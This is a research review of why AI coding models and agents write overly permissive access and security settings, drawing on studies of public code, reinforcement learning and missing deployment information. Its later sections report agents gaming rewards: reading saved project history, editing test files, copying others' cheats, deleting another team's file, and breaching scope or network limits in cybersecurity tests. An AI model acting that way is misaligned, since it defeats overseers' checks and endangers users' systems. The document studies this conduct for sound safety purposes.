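Under the new default, an agent could still open a table without protecting it. When a request fails for lack of a grant, the error message includes the exact command to add one, which Supabase presents as a way for agents to correct themselves. Supabase tells developers to add row-level security and a rule along with the grant, but an agent that runs only the suggested command will clear the error and leave the table readable by everyone, as it was under the old default. No study has yet measured how often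 this happens.

### Are applications built by people any safer?

None of these studies compares its applications with a matched group that people built without AI. Deng and colleagues found broken access control in 64.0% of the applications they sampled, and they cite a figure of 3.74% from OWASP, a software security non-profit. They warn against comparing the two directly, because OWASP's figures come from different kinds of software and different methods. An audit as thorough as theirs might also find flaws in most small applications that people wrote without AI in a week or two.

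The closest thing to a wider baseline is a scan by the security company UpGuard, which Abbi Labs summarises. UpGuard checked about 300,000 websites that use Supabase, whether written by people or AI, and requested a table called `users` from each database. It found 16,326 databases (about 5%) with tables that anyone could read, and 9,104 of them held personal data. Palmer found about twice that rate among Lovable projects, but his script tried every request on the home page, while UpGuard tried only one table name, and an unknown number of the UpGuard sites were also built with AI.

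Scans from outside also find some faults more easily than others. One script can check thousands of applications that put their database's address and public key in the page. A conventional application may have equally poor checks in its server code, but finding them requires investigating each site separately. Supabase is especially popular for vibe-coded applications, according to Wiz, so these scans would turn up many exposed AI-built sites even if conventional ones had just as many faults.

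## Do models copy permissive settings from public code, and do they know better?

Models probably learn some of their permissive settings from public code, but nobody has tested this on configurations. The closest experiment used ordinary Python functions, and it found that removing flawed examples from a model's training data cut the security issues in its output by about 45%. Large models can often point out an insecure setting when asked, so ignorance is a poor explanation for their defaults. But they tend to overrate the security of code they have just written.

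### How copying could produce a permissive default

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in a large collection that includes public repositories, tutorials and forum answers. People who write tutorials want the reader's first attempt to work, so they have a reason to open a port to every address and leave restricting access for later. A model trained on many such examples would tend to write the same setting when a request resembles the start of a tutorial. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of coding models, describes such code, which works but is insecure, as the "path of least resistance".

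Many papers suggest that models copy permissive settings from public code, but do not test this explanation. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) infers it from the faults in the generated code. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) gives the same explanation for the faults of models trained only to predict text. Neither paper varied the public code in the models' pretraining data.

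A wildcard can also be the most common value even when most files use narrow settings, because narrow values differ from file to file. Suppose 100 public files let clients reach a database. Thirty admit `0.0.0.0/0`, and the other seventy each admit a different office network. A model that always chose the most likely value would write `0.0.0.0/0` every time, because it appears thirty times and every other value appears once. A model can avoid this by leaving a placeholder for the user to fill in, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with bucket names in the AWS policy test.

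### How common permissive settings are in public code

The table below combines figures from two studies described earlier, on serverless applications and cross-origin settings, with figures from three others. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* searched Stack Overflow for posts about Ansible and Puppet, two tools that set up servers from text files. *Taught by the Flawed* (Xia and Alalfi, 2025) and *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) scanned Python functions from public repositories.

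| Public source | Pattern | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 789 serverless applications | `*` as a resource at least once | 45% |
| The same applications | A wildcard in the actions | 23% |
| Stack Overflow answers on cross-origin settings | `*` as the origin | 25% |
| 2,569 Stack Overflow posts on Ansible or Puppet | Administrator rights by default, or a service listening on every network interface | 0.9% |
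| 113,811 Python functions | Any warning from the scanner Bandit | 6% |
| 4.4 million Python functions | A security issue found by the scanner Semgrep | About 1% |

The last three shares are low partly because most forum posts and Python functions don't set access at all. The relevant rate for copying is how often people chose the broad setting when they had to choose one. The closest figures to that are 25% for cross-origin settings and 45% for policy resources, though the 45% is a share of applications, not of individual policies. Permissive choices are therefore common in public code, but not the majority in these two cases.

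Tutorials may also be a smaller part of the problem than the explanation suggests. For *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code*, Verdet and colleagues (2023) collected about 6,000 GitHub repositories containing Terraform files. After filtering, which included requiring at least two stars, 837 remained. Only 25 of these were tutorials, course exercises or deliberately insecure projects. The share could be higher among repositories without stars, which a training set may include. Many tutorials also appear on websites other than GitHub.

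Insecure settings can spread without tutorials, because developers reuse each other's configuration files. In *The Hidden Dangers of Public Serverless Repositories*, Marin, Kim and colleagues (2025) scanned 125,936 public infrastructure templates and found exploitable settings in some of them. They warn that someone could deliberately publish a dangerous template, and anyone who reused it would unknowingly misconfigure their own application.

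### A flawed example that spread for years

Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, traced one insecure example from public code into chatbots' answers. The example is a short server program, written in JavaScript for Node.js, that sends visitors files from a public folder. It joins the folder's path to whatever path the visitor requests, so a visitor who asks for `../../etc/passwd` can read files outside the folder. This is a coding flaw rather than a permissive setting, but it shows how a bad default could spread in the same way.

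The oldest copy Akhoundali and colleagues found dates from 2010. The same code later appeared in a Mozilla developer document, in Stack Overflow answers and in several programming courses. Commenters warned about the flaw in 2012, 2014 and 2018, but others tested the program and declared it safe. They had probably used a browser or the command-line tool `curl`, both of which remove the `../` before sending the request. As with a permissive setting, normal use gave no sign of a problem. The researchers broke into local copies of 1,756 GitHub projects that contained the pattern.

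They then asked popular chatbots, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Copilot, for a simple file server. Of 80 answers, 76 had the flaw. When they asked the chatbots to secure that code, 42 of 80 still had the flaw. When they asked for a secure server from the start, 56 of 80 had it.

This is good evidence that models repeat a popular mistake, but it doesn't prove they copied it. Joining the two paths is also the simplest way to write the program, so a model might make the mistake without having seen that example. These chatbots are old, and newer ones may do better.

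### Whether the pattern of faults fits

Models from different companies make similar mistakes, as we would expect if they learn from the same public code. The gap between generated and human files in Shaw's benchmark hardly varied between companies. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) found flaws in 48% to 62% of the programs from each of seven models. But companies also train their models in similar ways, so the similar mistakes could come from the training methods instead of the public code.

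The models don't seem to copy forum answers word for word. In *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered Stack Overflow questions that already had an accepted answer. On a measure of shared wording, the two models' code was 73% similar to each other but only 41% similar to the accepted answers.

Public code also doesn't easily explain some differences between companies' tools. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, gave 81 Python tasks to seven older tools. Enabling Flask's debug mode accounted for about 260 of the 995 flaws they found, but Amazon's CodeWhisperer never enabled it. The researchers suspect Amazon designed CodeWhisperer to avoid debug mode.

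All seven tools also avoided some well-known bad habits. None of them used the broken hash function MD5, which scanners often find in public code. When a task involved creating a file called `secret.txt`, the code gave access only to the file's owner, whereas the forum advice to use `chmod 777` would have opened it to everyone. In Rashidi's test, no model turned off Spring's protection against forged requests either. Companies may have filtered out examples of these habits or trained their models against them.

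Much public code is old, so a model that copies it should also produce dated code. The absence of MD5 from the tools' code counts against this, but many of the tools hashed passwords with SHA-256, which experts don't recommend for passwords because it is fast and lets attackers try guesses quickly. For configurations, researchers could check whether files with outdated syntax also contain more permissive settings, but nobody seems to have done so.

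If models copy public code, they should produce the most flaws where most examples are insecure. Blain and Noiseux found flaws in 87% of programs that tested integer arithmetic and 67% of those that allocated memory, compared with 25% for cryptography. They say that C code on the internet overwhelmingly lacks the check that prevents an overflow when a program allocates memory. This fits the prediction, but they didn't count the examples, and arithmetic checks may just be harder for models. Flood's explanation for the weak results on containers has the same limitation.

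Asking for security also helps with some tasks more than others, which fits the idea that models copy public code. In a smaller test by Blain and Noiseux, security instructions modestly improved authentication and cryptography but barely changed memory allocation. Most of the file servers also kept their flaw when the request asked for a secure one. In the study by Vargas and colleagues, general security advice helped much more with Terraform storage, perhaps because secure examples of it are easier to find. These tests used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

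Models also frequently make mistakes that may have been rare in their training data. Improta and colleagues found that maintainability problems made up 65% of the issues in one model's output but affected only about 20% of the flawed functions in its training data. Most came from two mistakes that are rare in human code: omitting the parentheses from a function call, and writing an `if` statement whose branches do the same thing.

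### Training on cleaned code

The most direct test is to train the same model on different data. Improta and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned (further trained) one copy on 4.4 million public Python functions with descriptions. Semgrep flagged quality issues in 4.98% of these functions. The researchers removed the flagged functions and those with syntax errors, then fine-tuned a second copy on the remaining 4.16 million. Both copies wrote code for the same 551,641 descriptions.

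| | Trained on all functions | Trained on cleaned functions |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with a quality issue | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Total issues | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Security issues (calculated from published shares) | About 5,030 | About 2,760 |
| Separate programming problems solved | 51% | 50% |

When only one copy wrote a flawed function, it was about six times as likely to be the copy trained on all the functions as the copy trained on the cleaned data. In one case, when asked to hash a vehicle listing's number, the copy trained on all the functions used MD5, while the other used SHA-256. Cleaning the data did not significantly change how many of the programming problems the model solved.

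The result is strong evidence that examples influence what a model writes by default. Security issues fell by about 45%, compared with 69% for all issues. Some of the remaining issues may come from DeepSeek-Coder's original training, which the researchers could not filter. Semgrep did both the filtering and the scoring, so the second copy may have kept flaws that Semgrep doesn't detect.

Xia and Alalfi ran a similar experiment with a smaller model, CodeT5, but it adds very little to the larger one. They tested only five prompts, and most of the answers were too incoherent to judge. In a database task, the copy of the model trained on all the data pasted a username straight into a query, which allows SQL injection. The copy trained on cleaned data used a safe placeholder but then repeated the same condition many times, so its query didn't work either.

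Nobody has published such an experiment for configurations. Keeping only files with no scanner findings would leave little to train on, because scanners report many findings even in human-written templates. It would also mostly teach a model to add missing protections. To test permissive settings, researchers would instead have to remove or rewrite particular values, such as inbound rules for `0.0.0.0/0`, and count how often each model then wrote them.

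### Spotting insecure settings in other people's files

A model might also write permissive settings because it doesn't recognise them as insecure. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, published in February 2026, first tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 169 insecure snippets from Stack Overflow, asking each model to analyse the code as a security expert. GPT-4o found the problem in 80% of the snippets and Gemini in 71%.

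The models did worse on complete files from GitHub, detecting 42% and 51% of the problems in 341 insecure files. With step-by-step instructions, GPT-4o's rate rose to about 90% and Gemini's to about two thirds. Some of these problems have little to do with access. In 75 of the files, the fault was a comment such as "TODO", which might reveal a weakness to an attacker. GPT-4o found only about seven of these comments with the general request.

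The published rates also make it possible to work out approximate results for settings that allow more access or check less:

| Setting in the GitHub files | Files | GPT-4o: general / guided | Gemini: general / guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service listening on every network interface | 13 | 10 / 13 | 6 / 9 |
| Administrator rights by default | 9 | 4 / 3 | 8 / 4 |
| Web traffic without TLS | 44 | 36 / 41 | 30 / 11 |
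| No check that a download is genuine | 19 | 9 / 11 | 14 / 10 |

Each model found nearly 70% of these settings when given the general request. With the guided instructions, GPT-4o did better but Gemini did worse, mainly because it missed every case of unencrypted traffic in the Ansible files.

GPT-4o had the most trouble detecting unnecessary administrator rights. With the guided instructions, only about one in fifteen of the Ansible files it flagged for this fault actually had it. A reader can recognise `http://` on sight, but has to know what a program does to judge whether it needs administrator rights. The numbers are small, but they suggest that models recognise a suspicious value more easily than an unnecessary permission.

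The same researchers had the models write scripts for 89 scenarios based on insecure patterns from the GitHub files. Of GPT-4o's scripts, 75% were insecure and came without a warning, and another 17% were insecure but included one. For Gemini, the figures were 56% and 37%. Some scenarios asked for an insecure choice, such as hashing passwords with the weak function SHA1, so the results measure how readily the models went along with a bad request, not what they would have chosen on their own.

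When the request also asked for "secure" code, the share of secure scripts rose from 7% to 17% for GPT-4o and only to 8% for Gemini. The share of insecure scripts without a warning fell by more, to 44% for GPT-4o and 34% for Gemini, so the models more often added a warning than changed the code. This suggests that they often detected the problem but still gave the user what the scenario described. Both models are now old, and the study did not ask them to review the scripts they had written.

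### Recognising faults in their own code

Blain and Noiseux, who founded a security company, tested whether models could identify flaws in their own code. Their software proves a flaw by finding an input that triggers it. They returned 89 programs with proven flaws to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable. The rate ranged from 67% for GPT-4o to 100% for Mistral Large.

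Every program in this test had a flaw, so a model that labeled all code vulnerable would have scored 100%. The wording of the request also encouraged the model to find something wrong. The GitHub test is better in this respect because it included 89 files without faults. Most of the problems GPT-4o reported in that test were real.

Some models write insecure settings alongside comments that warn against them. Morkonda and colleagues found code that turned on Flask's debug mode next to a comment saying to turn it off for production. Another comment read "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" A model can learn such comments from tutorials, where authors often put a warning beside a shortcut, so the comments don't prove judgement. This explanation is harder to apply to the experiment by Deng and colleagues, in which coding agents sometimes acknowledged the risk in projects they were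 seeing for the first time.

Models often overestimate how secure their own code is. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next write 36,000 Python programs for 100 security tasks. They asked each model how likely its program was to be secure, then tested the program with an attack. Only 5% to 17% of the programs, depending on the model and its settings, both worked and resisted the attack. On average, the stated probability was too high by about 24 percentage points for Gemini, 41 for Qwen and 46 for GPT-4o-mini.

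Part of the overconfidence comes from the scoring. Siddiq and colleagues told the model to assume that its program worked, but they counted every program that didn't work as insecure. They also looked at working programs alone and calculated the calibration error, which is the average difference between the stated probability and the actual success rate. The error fell from 0.46 to 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.25 to 0.15 for Gemini. An error of 0.29 is still large, as if a model gave programs an 80% chance of being secure when only 51% of them were.

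The results were worse when the models wrote security patches for real projects. In 70% to 83% of cases, the model rated an insecure patch at least 80% likely to be secure. Patches that didn't build accounted for 45% to 82% of the increase in calibration error, so a large part of the problem was that the models misjudged whether their code would run. All three models were better at judging whether code was secure than whether it worked.

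Siddiq and colleagues also had the models repair insecure programs. Some repairs required replacing a dangerous function with a safe one, and none of these succeeded. The models typically kept the dangerous function and added checks around it. When the instructions explicitly allowed changes that might break compatibility, GPT-4o-mini removed the vulnerability in 35% of cases and Gemini in 42%. The two models could therefore often remove the vulnerability, but didn't until the instructions allowed such changes. Hardly any of the repaired programs still worked, so there was some reason for caution. Narrowing a permissive setting similarly risks breaking something.

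### What a gap between knowing and doing implies

In the study by Vargas and colleagues, asking for security made a large difference to the Terraform files that Claude and Gemini wrote. Those models therefore didn't write permissive settings only because they had never learned the narrow ones. Ignorance is a more plausible explanation for the small open models in that study, whose results hardly changed. It may also explain some errors with unfamiliar services, where a model doesn't know the exact permission or resource name.

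Training data alone could still teach a model to write a setting that it would criticise, because a model learns which text tends to follow which context. Suppose half of all quick-start examples for web APIs use `*` as the cross-origin setting, but only 5% of examples that discuss security do. A model that learned both patterns would write `*` about half the time after a plain request and about 5% of the time after one that mentioned security. It could also explain in a review why `*` is dangerous, because it learned from public reviews that do so.

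The gap is evidence against ignorance as the cause, but it doesn't show whether copying is. A model that can identify the risk might still write a broad setting because its training rewarded working code, or because it lacked information about which addresses to admit.

In *GoodVibe*, Thang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that models have the necessary security knowledge but fall back on common insecure patterns. They identified the parts of each model that most affected its judgements about whether code was secure, then trained only those parts. The models wrote secure code more often afterwards, which suggests that judging code and writing it rely on some of the same parts. But the training used examples of secure code, so the models may have learned something new instead of applying what they already knew.

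The stage of training at which faults appear is better evidence of where they come from. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* reports that models trained only to predict text frequently wrote vulnerable code. Their code remained highly insecure after ordinary instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Later training therefore can't be the original source of those faults, though it could make them more or less common. The finding concerns ordinary code from models that are now old, and nobody has made the same comparison for access settings.

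## Does rewarding task success favour the broader setting?

Rewarding a model for working code could teach it to prefer broad settings, because they fail less often than narrow ones written from incomplete information. Agents trained with such rewards do take shortcuts, some in more than a tenth of test runs. But nobody has published a comparison of one model's access settings before and after this kind of training, and the training tasks developers have described don't seem to depend on access settings.

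### How a reward could favour breadth

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. On a coding task, the model attempts the same problem many times, and a program tests each attempt. A passing attempt might receive a reward of 1 and a failing one 0. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in passing attempts.

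Suppose an application needs an access policy, and the model writes a narrow one half the time and a broad one half the time. Suppose also that narrow policies pass the tests 25% of the time and broad ones 90% of the time. Out of 200 attempts, 25 narrow and 90 broad policies pass, so broad policies make up 78% of the successes. If the model is then trained to imitate only its successes, it will start the next round writing broad policies about 78% of the time. Two rounds later, the share is about 98%. This would happen even if the model couldn't classify policies as broad or narrow.

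These two probabilities come from the AWS prompting experiment on ten small applications, which involved no training, so they are only an illustration.

Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. If *r* is an option's average reward and *b* is the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off between reward and drift gives each option this weight:

```
starting probability × exp(r / b)
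```

With *b* at 0.2 and equal starting odds, the narrow policy's weight is 0.5 × exp(1.25), or about 1.7, and the broad policy's is 0.5 × exp(4.5), or about 45. The model would therefore choose the broad policy about 26 times for every narrow one. Other starting points and penalties give different results:

| Broad policies at the start | Penalty strength *b* | Broad policies after training |
|---|---|---|
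| 50% | 1.0 | 66% |
| 50% | 0.2 | 96% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 74% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 21% |

With no penalty, the broad policy is always the best choice. The starting share of broad policies also matters, so copying and reward could work together. Reward can amplify a model's habit of using wildcards if it has picked them up from public code, but a model that rarely writes them may keep writing mostly narrow policies.

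### When the narrow setting fails

The ratio of 26 to 1 depends on how much more often the narrow policy fails, and a coding agent can usually try again. If it gets three independent attempts before the final test, the narrow policy succeeds 58% of the time and the broad one almost always, which cuts the ratio to about 8 to 1. With ten attempts, the ratio is only 1.3 to 1. An agent that reads the permission error or looks up the bucket's real name should do better than one that guesses independently each time. Rewarding success may therefore favour broad policies most when the model has only one attempt.

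By the same calculation, the reward would favour opening access more than omitting protections. A cross-origin wildcard or a disabled certificate check can make a failing test pass. Tests seldom depend on whether a bucket keeps logs, so the reward would barely change the model's logging habits. Encryption with a customer's own key is an intermediate case, because uploads fail when a key permission is missing, and leaving the key out avoids that failure. Most of the scanner findings described earlier are missing protections, and many of those, such as absent flow logs, are hard to explain by a reward for passing tests.

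There is good evidence that wide access helps agents finish tasks. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark, with three runs under each of three sets of restrictions. The loosest set let the agent run as `root`, reach the whole internet and write to any folder. The next made it run as an ordinary user. The strictest also limited it to a fixed list of domains and let it write to only a few folders. The agents found out about a restriction only when an action failed.

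Every agent did worse under the strictest rules. Grok 4.5 lost the least, 7.1 percentage points, but its costs rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 18.3 points. The rules made seven of the tasks impossible, and on the other 82 the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of that drop came from losing `root`, since running as an ordinary user alone lowered the rate to 66.9%. When agents failed, they usually ran out of time or delivered wrong solutions rather than giving up early. Their successful runs used 26% more tokens than comparable runs without restrictions.

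Wide access helped mainly on tasks where the strict rules broke the benchmark's own solution. On these 32 tasks, the agents' success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5% under the strict rules. On the 50 tasks where that solution still worked, the rate fell by only two points, which could be chance. If training works the same way, it would reward the broader option for settings where the strict option blocks a common solution, and have little effect on other settings.

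However, Davidovich and colleagues varied the agents' own access, not the access that the agents granted to the software they were building. An agent running as `root` gains nothing by loosening a file's permissions, because it can already read the file. Training in an open environment could therefore weaken the incentive to write broad settings. It would also give the agent little practice at working within narrow ones, which might matter once it is deployed at a company that enforces them.

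### Shortcuts in training environments

Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting the tests or the environment instead of doing the task. It is common enough in training that developers build defences against it. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, reports that before its defences were in place, agents read the project's saved history, which can contain the answer, in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases. They also edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases and downloaded the published fix in 1.9%.

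*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on the model of that name, explains that training can reinforce such behaviour and raise scores without improving the model's work. The developers blocked the known ways of reaching existing answers, but further checks kept revealing new ways. *AuraForge* (2026) describes the same problem in tasks where an agent must rebuild a feature that the researchers removed. Agents found the original code in the project's history, and when the researchers hid the relevant changes, agents kept using the history that remained. They also recovered the original code from copies installed elsewhere on the machine, including among the files of the agent's own software.

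These agents mostly used access that someone else had left open, rather than opening it themselves. Editing a test file is closer to choosing a permissive configuration, since it can remove a check that keeps the agent from finishing its task. But this weakens a check on the agent's own work, while a broad network rule weakens the security of the user's system, so a model could learn one habit without the other.

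Instructions can also create pressure to pass, without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. If agents copy settings in the same way, one broad rule in a shared project could spread. That would fit the earlier finding that a project's conventions matter more than who writes the code.

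### Before and after reinforcement learning

The closest evidence to a before-and-after comparison concerns shortcuts in general. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up a program, that could be solved honestly or through shortcuts. In one log task, the honest method took about eight steps, but a model instead copied the answers from a file it found that was meant for the grader.

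Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share an architecture and early training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, and the gap was similar in all four families of tasks. Among OpenAI's models, the rate was 0.9% for GPT-4o and 11.8% for o3, which relies much more on reinforcement learning.

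Thaman treats the DeepSeek result as an observed association because the two models differ in all of their later training, not only in the use of rewards. The models were trained separately from the same base model, and Thaman doesn't report a rate for that base model. The lowest rates in the paper deserve little weight. Each family has ten instances of six steps, so a single shortcut would be more than 1% of the observations, yet the paper gives V3 a rate of 0.4% in one family. The gap between the two models is far larger than this discrepancy.

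Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to make shortcuts inevitable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took none on the standard tasks, and Thaman describes reinforcement learning as one part of their broader training. On harder versions, which offered the same shortcuts but took more work to complete without them, their shortcut rates rose to 1.8% and 1.2%. Neither increase is statistically significant alone, but the rate rose for all 13 models. A model that behaved this way with configurations would write a narrow policy for a familiar service and a wildcard for one whose permissions are hard to work out.

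Thaman also made the shortcuts harder to take, for example by protecting the grader's files. The average shortcut rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The models could therefore usually succeed without the shortcuts, unlike the agents that lost `root` in Terminal-Bench. A reward that depends only on passing doesn't favour a shortcut that only saves effort, but a time limit or a penalty for each step could.

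It is also unclear how far a learned shortcut spreads. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained two open models on examples of exploits and then tested them on 13 new kinds. When asked for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS 20B still used them about a quarter of the time, and Qwen 3 32B less than 5% of the time. After similar training, two models can be about equally good at finding shortcuts but use them unprompted at very different rates. EleutherAI taught the exploits directly, so the test doesn't show what rewarding task success alone would produce.

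### The Gray Swan results

Current models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which covers 20 models and averages results over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The table combines scores from both pages.

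| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, since the confidence intervals can be wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the full range, from 0.8% to 62.8%, is far too wide to be chance, and models from the same company can differ widely. Reinforcement learning is common among developers, so its use alone can't explain that range. The choice of tasks, the quality of the tests and any training against cheating probably matter more.

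Gray Swan keeps the 25 scenarios private to stop them from entering training data, so it is unknown whether any of them involves a configuration. Faisal lists three kinds of cheating that the test counts: tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In the one example he describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent misused access it already had. Opening a database to the internet to get a connection working could count as crossing a boundary, but nothing published shows that the test includes such a scenario.

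A low score therefore suggests that a model respects limits when a scenario makes them matter, but it is weak evidence that the model writes narrow settings. A request for "a database for my app" sets no limit on who may connect, so an agent could open the database to everyone without breaking an instruction.

### Agents that exceed their authority

Other tests used limits that the agent knew about. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave models cybersecurity tasks with a defined scope and explicit rules, and counted any breach of either as cheating. None of the prompts asked the models to cheat. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. The true rates may be higher, because the automatic monitor that found these cases may have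 missed some.

Some of these attempts involved access. Models looked for ways around network restrictions, tried to gain extra rights on systems outside the task, and used permissions they found in the test environment. These actions are more serious than choosing a broad default because the rules forbade them. But they are a worse guide to everyday configuration work, since the tasks were about breaking into systems, so a model that looks for weaknesses everywhere is partly doing what the task calls for. According to the Chinese report, AISI thinks the amount of cheating depends heavily on how developers trained a model, including any training meant to make it behave well, and not just on its ability.

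Evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. NIST describes a study in which more capable models generally cheated more on deliberately impossible versions of common benchmarks. In Gray Swan's newer test, some of the most capable models cheated least. The two results may not conflict, because cheating is the only way to pass an impossible task.

Reports from ordinary users provide little evidence about which settings agents choose. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents and uses a language model to sort them into categories, which can overlap. The model labels 43.4% as overeagerness, 6.6% as unauthorised access and 1.2% as test tampering. No category covers cases where an agent left access too broad. The complaints are unverified, and users rarely notice unnecessary permissions.

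### Whether training ever tests a configuration

A reward can favour a broad setting only if the setting affects the test result. The training tasks in *LEGO-RL*, *MiMo-V2.6* and *AuraForge* involve existing code projects, and the examples in *MiMo-V2.6* are repairs to Python projects such as Django and Matplotlib. Tests for such repairs can pass without a cloud account, so an access policy wouldn't affect the reward. Companies publish little about their training, and some may well deploy generated infrastructure and test it, but doing this for thousands of attempts would be slow and expensive. In a simulated cloud that doesn't enforce permissions, `*` and a narrow policy would produce the same test result.

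If training checked only whether a configuration file is valid, it wouldn't favour broad rules much either, because a broad rule and a narrow one can be equally valid. Shaw also found no clear link across models between valid files and scanner findings.

The AWS policies are also hard to reconcile with a strong effect of this kind. If rewards had trained Claude Opus 4.6 to write whatever runs, it should have filled in missing names with wildcards, but without guidance it often left placeholders instead. In Rashidi's test, too, none of the models turned off Spring's protection against forged requests.

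Neither test let the model run its work and respond to failures, as coding agents do. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* describes agents that receive error messages and failed tests, revise their work and try again, and that may also edit infrastructure files and create cloud resources. Such an agent may see a permission error disappear as soon as it broadens a rule. Deng and colleagues attributed some flaws in deployed applications to this kind of fix, but this doesn't establish that reinforcement learning was responsible, because a model that had never been rewarded for passing tests might have learned the same fix from online forums.

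## What happens when the model lacks information about the user and the deployment?

A request such as "a database for my app" leaves out facts that determine the right access setting, so the model has to guess them or ask. Missing information probably explains part of the insecurity of generated code, because the same models write much more secure code when a prompt adds a sentence about the data or the purpose. It is a weaker explanation for a tendency towards broad access, because a model that doesn't know who will connect could just as well guess too narrowly. Under most plausible assumptions about the harm from each mistake, the narrow guess is also the better one.

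### What a short request leaves out

Suppose the developer of the upload service makes a one-sentence request for its database. The model has no information about whether the service is a demonstration or already has customers, which affects how much harm an open port could do. It can't fill in the source of the network rule without information about who should reach the database. It also lacks the names of the bucket, key and network, which a narrow policy has to contain.

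A coding agent can look up some of this information, such as which buckets are in the cloud account or the website's address in the project's files. But there may be no file showing that a partner company will need access next month, or that the "test" database holds a copy of real customer records. A model that answers a single message can't look up anything, and its AWS policies were sometimes too narrow to work because names were missing.

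Yang, Gruizenga and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis*, built 300 vague Terraform tasks by having a language model rewrite precise requests. One precise request was for a routing policy that splits users between two copies of a database. In the vague version, someone complains that the database is slow for users in other regions and asks for faster reads. Systems with different networks and security settings could satisfy that request. About 90% of the generated files passed Terraform's own checks at the first attempt, whether or not they matched what the user wanted. A wrong guess about access would therefore rarely cause an error before deployment.

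Users can supply the missing facts, but often don't. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes a small set of coding sessions in which participants who revised their prompts with security in mind got more secure code than those who accepted the answer to a single functional prompt.

### When a broad guess is the cheaper one

Whether a broad guess is reasonable depends on how likely each kind of mistake is and how much harm it would do. Suppose the model must choose between a network rule for one guessed address and a rule for `0.0.0.0/0`, which lets everyone in. Using invented figures, suppose also that the guessed address is wrong half the time, which blocks someone who needs access, and that the broad rule carries a 2% chance that a stranger does damage.

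| | Throwaway test | Live service |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if the narrow rule blocks someone | $10 | $200 |
| Expected cost of the narrow rule (50%) | $5 | $100 |
| Cost if a stranger does damage | $50 | $50,000 |
| Expected cost of the broad rule (2%) | $1 | $1,000 |

For the throwaway test, the broad rule is cheaper by $4. For the live service, it is more expensive by $900. If the model doesn't know which of the two it is working on, and *s* is the probability that the service is live, the expected costs are:

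```
Narrow rule:    100s + 5(1 − s)
Broad rule:   1,000s + 1(1 − s)
```

The two are equal when *s* is 4/904, or about 0.4%. The model should therefore write the broad rule only if it assigns a probability above 99.5% to the database being a throwaway. The threshold for *s* depends on the invented costs, but it stays low across a wide range of them. If damage to the live service cost $10,000 instead of $50,000, the threshold would be about 4%.

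Asking the developer may cost less than either guess. Suppose a question takes a dollar's worth of the developer's attention and there is an even chance that the service is live. Without asking, the expected cost is $52.50 for the narrow rule and $500.50 for the broad rule. Asking whether the service is live lowers the expected cost only to $51.50, because the model still has to guess the address. Asking which address will connect lowers it to about $1, because the model can then write a narrow rule that works.

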